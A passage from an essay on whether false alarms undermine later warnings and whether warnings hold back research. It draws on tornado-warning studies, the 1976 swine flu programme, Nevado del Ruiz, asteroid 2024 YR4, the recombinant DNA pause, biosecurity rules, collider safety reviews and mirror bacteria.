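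Most American tornado warnings are false alarms, which could make later warnings less effective. In 2003 the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that were false alarms, was 0.76. Forecasters count a warning as false unless a tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. In *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), Barnes and co-authors doubted that false alarms discouraged people from heeding warnings as much as forecasters feared. They also thought that a simple count of hits and misses overlooked close calls. A family that sees a tornado pass just outside the warned area may take the next warning more seriously.

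Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. After allowing for other differences, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. However, they had no record of what anyone did on hearing a warning, and areas with many false alarms might differ from others in ways they could not measure.

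In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area. People were less likely to have taken any protective action in counties where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false alarms. If the researchers measured that share in percentage points, as the size of their estimates suggests, a share 10 points higher went with about 18% lower odds of taking any action.

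These people did not seem to have noticed the false alarms. Almost 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false alarms. Their ratings also did not predict whether they took action. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who do not remember them, unless they leave a vague distrust. Something else about those counties could also explain the result, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

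Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings did not predict whether people took protective action. But the county ratios were imprecise. About 30% of participants lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, and a county with only two or three warnings can easily reach 100% by chance. This noise makes a real effect harder to detect.

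Recent studies of other hazards have also found little sign of the effect. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a survey of 419 people in Japan after a heavy-rain warning in 2023, found no significant difference in behaviour between those who thought false alarms were common and those who did not. In October 2024 Israel's earthquake warning system misread a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent its first public alert to more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026), a survey of 1,043 people soon afterwards, found that most were still motivated to follow the system's guidance. Respondents were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts.

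A long run of false alarms may well lead to deaths, though researchers disagree. The Israeli survey suggests that people can forgive a single false alarm, but it measured attitudes rather than behavior. People in Carnation might also have said after the first siren that they would evacuate again.

### Waiting until the evidence is stronger

A weather service could reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence before issuing a warning, but it would then miss more tornadoes, which also damages its credibility. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the US weather service made more of either kind of error trusted it less, and that those with less trust were less inclined to respond to future warnings.

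Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives simply by accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. They therefore did not recommend fewer warnings, although they had the strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect.

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the trade-off in a laboratory. Students played the manager of a company that keeps roads free of ice. Each night they could spend $1,000 of play money on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how likely freezing had to be before the program recommended salt.

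The table shows the results. A compliance score of 1 means that students who received the advice made the recommended choice no more often than students who did not.

| Chance of freezing needed to recommend salt | Recommendations in 60 nights | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 1.17 |
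| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 1.00 |

Students followed the advice less when it produced the most false alarms, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But they also followed it less when it produced the fewest, perhaps because the advice had missed so many freezing nights. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference.

Students complied more when they saw the chance of freezing as well as a temperature forecast and a recommendation. At the 20% threshold, their compliance score was 1.20, compared with 1.11 for students who saw only the forecast and recommendation. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the researchers considered the cry-wolf effect moderate. Students risking play money over 60 imaginary nights may behave differently from families deciding whether to leave home.

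The 20% threshold was the best one for the students' finances, yet 64% of its recommendations were false alarms. The best threshold will produce many false alarms whenever missing a danger is much worse than taking a precaution. If officials rightly warn about every danger with at least a 1% chance of being real, most of their warnings may be false. A high false-alarm ratio therefore does not by itself show that they have warned too often.

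The public may not consider missed dangers worse than false alarms. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on how much people would pay for warnings of different quality, in which participants seemed not to distinguish between the two kinds of error. People who count every error equally will think badly of a system that makes many minor errors to avoid a few serious ones.

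### The swine flu epidemic that never came

In early 1976, flu broke out among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Tests showed that several had caught a strain related to one found in pigs. Scientists thought the strain resembled the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Few people under 50 had antibodies to the new strain. Later blood tests suggested that it had infected as many as 230 soldiers.

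In March David Sencer, the director of the US Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. He argued in a memorandum that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending on health better than unnecessary deaths. He was comparing C with L, but he gave no value for p. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later reconstructed the decision for the government, found in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%, while Sencer had written of a strong possibility.

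Russell Alexander, a member of the committee that advised Sencer's agency, suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were more signs of an epidemic. Others thought flu would spread too quickly for health workers to vaccinate people in time. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate every American.

Vaccination began in October, although nobody had found an outbreak beyond Fort Dix. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by 16 December, when the government suspended the programme after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Investigators estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred in all. In 2003 an Institute of Medicine committee reviewed the research and concluded that the evidence favoured a causal link.

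This was clearly a false alarm, because the outbreak had ended months before anyone received the vaccine. Officials could still have been right to warn people, since even a 2% chance of another 1918 pandemic would have justified making a vaccine. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, without planning to reconsider if the virus failed to spread. Alexander's proposal would have kept most of the protection against a pandemic and avoided most of the harm from a false alarm, if health workers could have moved fast enough.

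Sencer lost his job in early 1977. The affair also gave Americans a reason to distrust later vaccination campaigns. It is difficult to say how much of any distrust came from the false alarm, because the vaccine also paralysed people, which is harder to forgive than a pandemic that did not arrive.

### The evacuation that came too late at Nevado del Ruiz

Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, became restless in late 1984. In September 1985 a steam explosion sent a mudflow 27 kilometres down one of its valleys. In October Colombian scientists produced a hazard map showing that mudflows from an eruption could reach the town of Armero. Mudflows had buried the same site in 1595 and 1845. Some officials and business leaders complained that the map was alarmist and would damage the local economy.

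On the afternoon of 13 November the volcano exploded again, and ash fell on Armero. Officials met in the regional capital, while local radio told residents to stay calm. Just after nine that evening a larger eruption melted part of the ice cap. The resulting mudflows took about two and a half hours to reach Armero, but most people there received no effective order to leave. More than 20,000 of the town's roughly 29,000 residents died, many of them within walking distance of higher ground.

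The volcanologist Barry Voight, who reconstructed the disaster in a 1990 paper, concluded that the authorities had been unwilling to accept the economic and political damage from an early evacuation or a false alarm, and had delayed acting until the last possible minute. Their plan could have worked if somebody had seen the eruption, passed on a warning and got people out of bed in time, but a storm hid the summit and the power failed in Armero.

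The authorities were right that evacuations are expensive. Kaplan (2026), in *Should We Flee?*, estimates that American counties with hurricane evacuation orders had fewer deaths than similar counties without them, but also lower incomes and employment into the second year after the storm. He finds that only about a quarter of recent orders were worth their cost when he includes these losses, compared with 64% when he counts only the lives saved. Moving everyone out of Armero for months might have been hard to justify in September, when nobody knew whether or when the volcano would erupt. By the evening of 13 November, though, officials could have told people to spend one night on the hills. If that had been a false alarm, people would have lost a night's sleep and might have been less willing to go the next time.

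The swine flu and Ruiz cases show that the value of waiting depends on the situation. In 1976 each month without a new outbreak was evidence that the swine flu pandemic was not coming, whereas at Ruiz the decisive evidence arrived only after the mudflow had already started. The two cases do not show whether officials generally warn too much or too little, because people remember both for going badly.

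### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid, 2024 YR4, about 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. A month later, astronomers put the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 at more than 1%, and an international warning network issued a public notice. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and fell to 0.004% within a week.

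Astronomers had said that the probability might rise before it fell. Their early measurements left a long stretch of space where the asteroid might be that day, and Earth covered a small part of it. Each new measurement shortened the stretch. While Earth remained inside, it covered a larger share, so halving the stretch would roughly double the probability. The probability fell sharply once Earth lay outside the stretch.

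When the danger disappeared, the astronomers had nothing to retract, because an event given a 3% chance should fail to happen about 97 times out of 100. Their colleagues did have to withdraw a warning in 1998, after one day. Mackie writes in *False Alarms and Near Misses* that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as readily as before.

The estimated chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon in 2032 also rose, to about 4% during 2025, before observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out an impact.

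The astronomers seem to have kept their credibility, although only surveys of public trust before and after could confirm this. They had advantages that most people who warn about speculative risks lack. They could calculate the probability from the laws of motion, they expected better measurements, and the possible impact was almost eight years away, so nobody had to evacuate a city while they worked. A biologist who puts the chance of a catastrophe from mirror life at 3% cannot calculate that figure from an equation, and she may wait decades to learn whether she was right to worry.

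### Dangers that can happen only once

People who live with tornadoes can eventually judge how reliable the warnings are by comparing them with what happened. This won't work for a danger that could end civilisation, because anyone alive to check will find that every past warning was a false alarm, whether the chance of catastrophe each time was one in ten or one in a million.

The case for saving credibility is also less clear when a danger would kill everyone. An expert who keeps quiet about one tornado can use the trust she has saved when the next one comes, but after a disaster that killed everyone there would be no later warnings to protect. She may still have a good reason to wait if she expects better evidence about the same danger while there is still time to act.

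The argument is stronger when the later warning is about a different danger. After a failed prophecy about nanobots, people may ignore a biologist who warns about a virus, though she had nothing to do with the prophecy. Jeannette Sutton, who studies disaster warnings, gives Nautilus the more ordinary example of someone who turns off phone alerts after too many messages about missing people and then misses one about a deadly tornado. Because a false alarm may damage other people's credibility, those who raise alarms may do so too freely.

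Nobody knows how much false alarms weaken later warnings about speculative risks. The tornado studies measured responses to frequent warnings from one agency about a familiar hazard. Lim told Nautilus that these responses might be a poor guide even to how people would respond to a warning about an unprecedented dam failure. Applying the tornado findings to a warning about self-copying machines requires a much larger extrapolation.

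### When and how to warn

Experts can reduce the risk of crying wolf by stating how likely they think a danger is. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an experiment with another forecasting game, found that more people took precautions when given probabilities than when given unqualified recommendations, because false certainty made the recommendations more prone to the cry-wolf effect. Giving people both kept most of the benefits of each. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports that people trusted tornado warnings more, and better understood how likely a tornado was, when the warnings included probabilities.

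Probabilities can also make people too relaxed. In an earlier version of the road-salting experiment, students who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions overall than students who saw only a temperature. But they salted less often than the other group when the chance of freezing was only slightly above the level at which salting was worth the cost. Speculative risks often have low probabilities and very large possible losses, so an expert who says "3%" should explain why 3% is enough to justify what she recommends.

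Her recommendation should depend on how strong the evidence is and how soon people must act. When the estimated chance of an asteroid impact was 3%, astronomers asked for more telescope time. In 1976 the government could have stored the swine flu vaccine and said in advance what would lead it to start or cancel vaccination. If evidence will improve before the last chance to act, it is reasonable to start with cheap steps and delay expensive ones. If the last chance may come before the evidence improves, as it did in Armero, waiting for certainty means accepting the disaster if the danger is real.

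Officials can reasonably consider their credibility when deciding whether and when to issue a warning. An official in a town below a volcano might decide not to sound the siren tonight because she fears that people will ignore it next week, but that fear gives her no reason to tell them the volcano is safe.

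## Whether warnings hold back research

Officials near a volcano worry that a warning will cause panic and hurt the local economy, but a scientist who keeps quiet about a danger in her own field may be trying to protect the research. The harm a precaution would do to research can be a good reason to oppose it, but it isn't evidence that the experiment is safe.

The argument that warnings harm research tends to conflate four things: talk of a danger, researchers' own avoidance of a subject, voluntary pauses, and binding rules. Each can happen without the rest, and some hold back research far more than others. To judge the argument, we need to know what work stopped in each case, and for how long.

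Warnings alone may not measurably delay research. In December 2003, the month Drexler and Smalley's exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Federal spending on the field rose from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.2 billion in 2005. The collapse in support that Smalley feared did not happen, though spending might have risen faster if nobody had mentioned nanobots. Drexler complained that the programme's leaders had shut out his branch of the field, molecular manufacturing.

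### Researchers who avoid a subject

A chilling effect occurs when researchers avoid or abandon legitimate work because of controversy or rules, or for fear of either. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) measured one that began in the US Congress. In 2003 several Republican members asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to justify ten grants, most of them for studies of sexual behaviour. A staff member then sent the agency the wrong document, which listed more than 250 grants and 157 researchers. The NIH reviewed and defended every grant, and no researcher lost funding.

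Two to three years later, Kempner surveyed the 162 researchers involved, and 82 replied. Half said they now kept words such as "gay" and "needle-exchange" out of the titles and summaries of their grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7% had redesigned studies to make them less sensitive, and 17% had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four people had changed jobs or left the country because of the controversy, including one who gave up academic research. About 10% said they felt proud to be on the list, though some of those it had encouraged also censored themselves.

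Kempner says her study cannot show that the controversy caused these changes. She relied on people's memories and had no comparison group, and the most upset researchers may have been more eager to reply or too frightened to do so. If none of the 80 researchers who didn't reply had dropped a study, the true share would be about 9% instead of 17%. Even 9% would be a lot of researchers dropping studies during a controversy in which every grant survived.

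The politicians called this research a waste of money and did not claim that it could cause a catastrophe, so the figures may not apply to warnings about danger. A count of dropped studies would also be harder to interpret after such a warning. A virologist who abandons an experiment because colleagues have convinced her that it is too risky has stopped for a good reason. If she still thinks it is safe but stops because she fears bad publicity, the warning has had a chilling effect. The count would include both cases, so someone would have to ask scientists why they stopped.

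Pressure can come from colleagues as well as politicians. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada in which 9–25% of academics and 43% of PhD students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who reported controversial findings.

Self-censorship can also make dangerous work harder to find. Kempner's respondents mostly carried on with their research but gave it blander titles, and she points out that this made the research difficult to search for. If virologists did the same, a reviewer looking for risky experiments would miss some of them.

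### The pause on recombinant DNA

The best-known voluntary pause in research had its origins in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into bacteria. He postponed the experiment after other biologists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. By 1973 scientists had found an easy way to splice DNA from different species, and many laboratories wanted to use it.

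In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain kinds of splicing experiment until somebody had assessed the risks. They admitted that they were relying on judgement because there was little evidence of harm, and that the pause would delay some worthwhile research. Scientists around the world appear to have complied.

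In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead, with stricter precautions where the estimated risk was higher. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits. The pause had lasted about seven months for most of the work.

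Binding rules lasted much longer. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines for the research it funded, some of them stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. A few weeks later the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped the riskier experiments. It let them resume about seven months later, after a panel of residents studied the question and recommended a few extra safeguards.

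The NIH guidelines hindered one attempt to make human insulin, but it is hard to say whether diabetics got the drug any later as a result. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to a high-security laboratory in England because the NIH required more containment than he had at home. Contamination ruined the experiment. Meanwhile, scientists working with Genentech, a new Californian company, had built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently. That September they announced that bacteria had made human insulin, and American regulators approved it in 1982.

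By then the NIH had relaxed its guidelines. At a workshop in 1977, specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of bacteria could not become an epidemic pathogen, and experiments over the next two years were also reassuring. The agency began making large cuts to its requirements at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

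Watson later regretted signing the letter. He said that he and his colleagues had cried wolf without having seen or heard one, and he complained that the rules had held up research on tumour viruses. Berg defended the pause in a 2008 essay in *Nature*. He argued that scientists had earned the public's trust by raising the problem themselves and letting journalists watch them discuss it, and that this had allowed the research to flourish.

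The history partly supports both views. The trouble in Cambridge came after the scientists' warning, and members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, as Watson might have predicted. But none of the bills became law, perhaps because the NIH already had rules for the research, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. To know whether the pause increased trust, we would have to know how the public would have reacted if it had first heard about the experiments from a worried technician or a newspaper.

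### What fifty years without a disaster proves

Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA. For the first few years this is weak evidence of safety, because laboratories were taking strict precautions that might have prevented one. Since then, scientists have done an enormous number of these experiments with much lighter precautions. If ordinary gene splicing were as dangerous as some people feared in 1974, somebody would probably have noticed by now, so the warning seems to have been a false alarm for most of these experiments.

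This evidence doesn't show that the pause was a mistake, because Berg and his colleagues had to decide before most of it existed. The length of a delay can also affect whether it is justified. Suppose a line of research is worth $2 billion a year and might cause a $100 billion disaster. A complete six-month pause costs $1 billion, so the action threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. A complete ten-year ban costs $20 billion, which raises the threshold to 20/120, or about 17%. Someone who puts the probability of disaster at 5% should support the pause and oppose the ban.

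Someone could therefore agree with Berg about the 1974 letter and with Watson about some of the rules that followed. The pause was short and gave scientists time to learn more. By 1978 they had learned a good deal, so it was harder to defend a rule under which Gilbert had to go to England to work on an insulin gene.

### What binding rules cost

The best measurements of how much rules hold back research come from work on anthrax and Ebola. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. Congress then passed laws that restricted who could handle a list of dangerous organisms and required laboratories to guard and document them. People often propose similar controls for speculative risks, though this danger was not speculative because it had a precedent.

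Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2010) compared the number of research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover. The table gives their figures as Morse (2015) reports them in *Pathogen Security*. The last column is the earlier figure divided by the later one.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
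|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on the bacterium the laws did not cover also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing by that bacterium's increase leaves a rise in cost per paper of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Morse gives several reasons why these figures may still be too high. Dias and her colleagues did not allow for changes in the kind of research, and experiments on animals in high-security laboratories are expensive under any rules. Funding also grew enormously after the attacks, and a laboratory that suddenly receives ten times as much money is unlikely to publish ten times as many papers. Morse had an interest in the question, since he worked for the agency that enforces many of the rules and had helped design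 the first version in 1996.

Researchers' accounts suggest that biosecurity rules did delay some research and divert some of its funding. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, told Grant that she had needed about a month to get clearance for a top-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, newcomers were waiting six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one. Her team had spent nine months trying to obtain a virus sample from a German institute. In a survey that Morse cites, about 40% of researchers said they had used research money to pay for security improvements.

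Other fears did not come true. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few institutions had come to control access to the field. The number of papers on anthrax and Ebola went up, but authors left the field faster than before, and American anthrax researchers worked less with foreign ones. Still, in another survey cited by Morse, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these organisms.

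Nobody has measured the benefit nearly as well. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories reported no thefts of the listed organisms, and investigators confirmed only one loss in 3,412 shipments. But thefts may have been just as rare before anyone had to report them.

### Bird flu and the rules that followed

In 2011, two research groups with NIH funding found evidence that scientists could create a more transmissible version of the H5N1 bird flu virus. Critics thought the work too dangerous to do or publish, while its defenders said it would help the world prepare for a pandemic. In January 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), flu scientists announced a 60-day moratorium on some of this research. It lasted about a year because they decided to wait while governments wrote new rules. Both groups published their papers in 2012.

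The US government later imposed pauses of its own. The table compares them with the pauses on recombinant DNA.

| Start | Who stopped the work | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Scientists, voluntarily | Some recombinant DNA experiments | About 7 months for most |
| 1976 | Cambridge city council | Riskier recombinant DNA experiments in the city | About 7 months |
| 2012 | Flu scientists, voluntarily | Some research on H5N1 | About a year (60 days planned) |
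| 2014 | US government | Funding for 21 projects on flu and two other viruses, 10 of which it later exempted | Just over 3 years |
| 2025 | US government | 40 projects that might count as dangerous | Still on hold in September 2026 |

These cases suggest that a pause ends sooner if the people who call it also plan how to end it. In their 1974 letter, the gene-splicing scientists asked for an international meeting, and that meeting lifted most of the restrictions. The flu scientists chose an end date without knowing what would have changed by then. Five cases can't establish a rule, though, and the research that stopped in 2014 and 2025 may have been more dangerous than gene splicing.

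Frequent rule changes are also expensive. American universities had spent months preparing for a new policy on risky biological research due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an order to replace it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that by 9 May only the NIH had told institutions anything about how it would carry out the order.

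The replacement was approved more than a year later, on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the US health agency ASPR. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, work that could give an organism certain harmful new properties and have serious consequences for society. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. An independent body will review borderline projects.

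Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of organisms, but the new one could apply to any biological agent. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that institutions must check all their life-science research against the policy and could lose federal funding for up to five years if they break the rules. Agencies have 120 days to publish detailed guidance. According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), the policy is due to take effect in mid-November.

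Scientists disagree about what the new US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research will do. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes it and says it would bar experiments like the disputed H5N1 studies. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. It also reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, says the policy's wording is so unclear that it could turn out either too lax or too strict.

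The projects suspended in 2025 partly support the complaint about vagueness. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and that some of the suspended work was on antibodies. Someone who thinks the H5N1 experiments were reckless could consistently want the tuberculosis projects to resume. If a rule stops a lot of harmless research and a little dangerous research, narrowing it would lower C without changing L much.

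### Who should judge an experiment's safety

The people best able to assess a dangerous experiment are often the ones who want to do it. In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people worried that it might create a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. The laboratory's director asked four physicists to assess the risk. One of them, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the collider.

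They had strong theoretical reasons to think that the disaster was impossible. They also calculated upper limits on the risk from the survival of the Moon, where cosmic rays have been producing violent collisions on the surface for 4.5 billion years. A second team, at the European laboratory CERN, used the survival of stars to argue that the chance of disaster during the collider's ten years of operation was below 1 in 50 million.

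Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, accepts that the true risk may be zero but objects to the upper limits on the risk that the physicists considered acceptable. With six billion people on Earth, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected 120 deaths. The second team concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", although under its calculated limit the Earth's destruction could be very likely over that time. The Brookhaven team's first draft described a limit of 1 in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

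After Kent objected, the Brookhaven team removed the reassuring remarks and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. It still thought the theoretical arguments were enough, which Kent calls a defensible position. But Kent understood that the government had already approved the experiments on the basis of the original version, and the laboratory's website was still directing readers to that version in October 2002.

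These errors suggest that experts who badly want an experiment to go ahead can overlook mistakes that an outsider would notice, though they don't show that the collider was dangerous or that anyone was dishonest. Kent proposed that society agree on a limit on acceptable risk before anyone plans a particular experiment, and that people with no stake in the experiment then debate, well in advance, whether it meets the limit. This would make it harder for physicists to calculate a risk first and then decide that it was small enough.

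Such people are hard to find, because someone who understands heavy-ion collisions well enough to check the calculations has probably spent years hoping for a better collider. Johnson, in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, suggests that judges could examine the assessors as well as the physics. They could ask whether the assessors were independent, whether their institutions had pressured them, and how far their conclusions rested on untested assumptions. He thinks courts should be able to stop an experiment on these grounds, but warns that basic research might die if courts refused to allow any uncertain risk. A laboratory could also pay outside physicists a fixed fee to look for errors, whether or not they found any.

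### When the safety argument might be wrong

Even an honest and independent assessor can make a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, the argument itself is much more likely than that to contain an error. The overall risk is

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed).

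Suppose the risk of disaster given in a safety report is one in a billion if the report's argument is sound. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

Experts have made serious mistakes in this kind of calculation. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the energy its designers had predicted, because they had overlooked an important nuclear reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

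Physicists can reasonably reply that a mistake in a safety argument doesn't make the experiment dangerous. If there is no other reason to expect a disaster, the probability of one when the argument is flawed may be far below 1 in 1,000. If it were one in a million, the overall risk in the example would be only about two in a billion.

A safety review can also use several arguments. In 2008 five physicists, most of them from CERN, assessed the safety of its new Large Hadron Collider. They relied on established theory and on the fact that the Earth and dense stars have survived bombardment by cosmic rays. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if the arguments depend on the same assumption about cosmic rays, one mistake could invalidate both.

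This creates a problem for Kent's proposal. He argues that consistency with official policy on radiation requires keeping the annual risk of a global catastrophe no higher than about one in a million billion. If any safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, an experiment could meet that limit only if the chance of disaster when the argument is wrong were below one in a thousand billion. Hardly anyone could defend such a figure. Governments would have to ban every new collider or ignore the limit, and they would probably ignore it. It might work better to agree beforehand on the evidence an experiment needs, such as two unrelated arguments that hostile reviewers have failed to refute.

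The safety reviews of the colliders took a few physicists some months and delayed research very little. The collider at Brookhaven opened in 2000. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider went to court in 2008 and failed to stop it. A faulty electrical connection between two of its magnets caused a much longer delay, shutting it down for 14 months starting that September.

### Mirror bacteria

Some of the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria were calling for an end to their own project, so their conflict of interest was the opposite of that of the physicists at Brookhaven. Asimov Press reports that the group included recipients of a $3 million US government grant, awarded in 2019, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The biologists said that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

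The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked for a narrow restriction. Two of them acknowledge in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that many breakthroughs in biology would not have happened if scientists had been unable to work freely. Individual mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and they could make useful drugs. According to BBC Science Focus, mirror versions of some proteins seem to last longer in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune response. The Straits Times calls for global rules against mirror life that would still allow such molecules.

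A ban on making a mirror bacterium would therefore delay very little research now, because nobody knows how to make one. A ban that also covered earlier steps would hold back more. Ting Zhu, who hopes that a mirror-image ribosome will speed up drug discovery, would lose research he is doing today if a government banned work on the ribosome too. But the earlier steps would also make a mirror bacterium possible, so a ban on only the last step might come too late.

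Some critics also doubt the danger. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that Perrin, an immunologist, thought the scientists had not said enough about how the immune system might respond or about the many drugs that might help. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist who worked on the warning, told the association that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed because an escape could devastate the world. His argument concerns the size of the loss, L, whereas Perrin was questioning its probability, p. Scientists could do more to answer Perrin by testing how immune cells react to isolated mirror-image molecules, which would not require making a mirror organism.

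At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a global moratorium. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, which describes both, reports that Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told the magazine he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

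Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against the research. The new American policy, ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), comes closest. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the work it covers. The policy governs federal money, so a private company could still go ahead, although the administration says it wants Congress to regulate privately funded research too. Zhu works in China, where the policy does not apply. American scientists who want to build a mirror-image ribosome must wait for guidance, due in November, to learn whether it will be treated as a useful molecule or as a step towards a mirror organism.

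## What the record of past warnings and dismissals shows

It may take decades to learn whether the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria were right. Many older warnings have already proved true or false, so one way to judge how far to trust experts' dismissals is to look at how earlier dismissals turned out.

People who cite past dismissals often start with Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Two days later the Otago Daily Times, a New Zealand newspaper, reported the remark in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the heading "A theory exploded".

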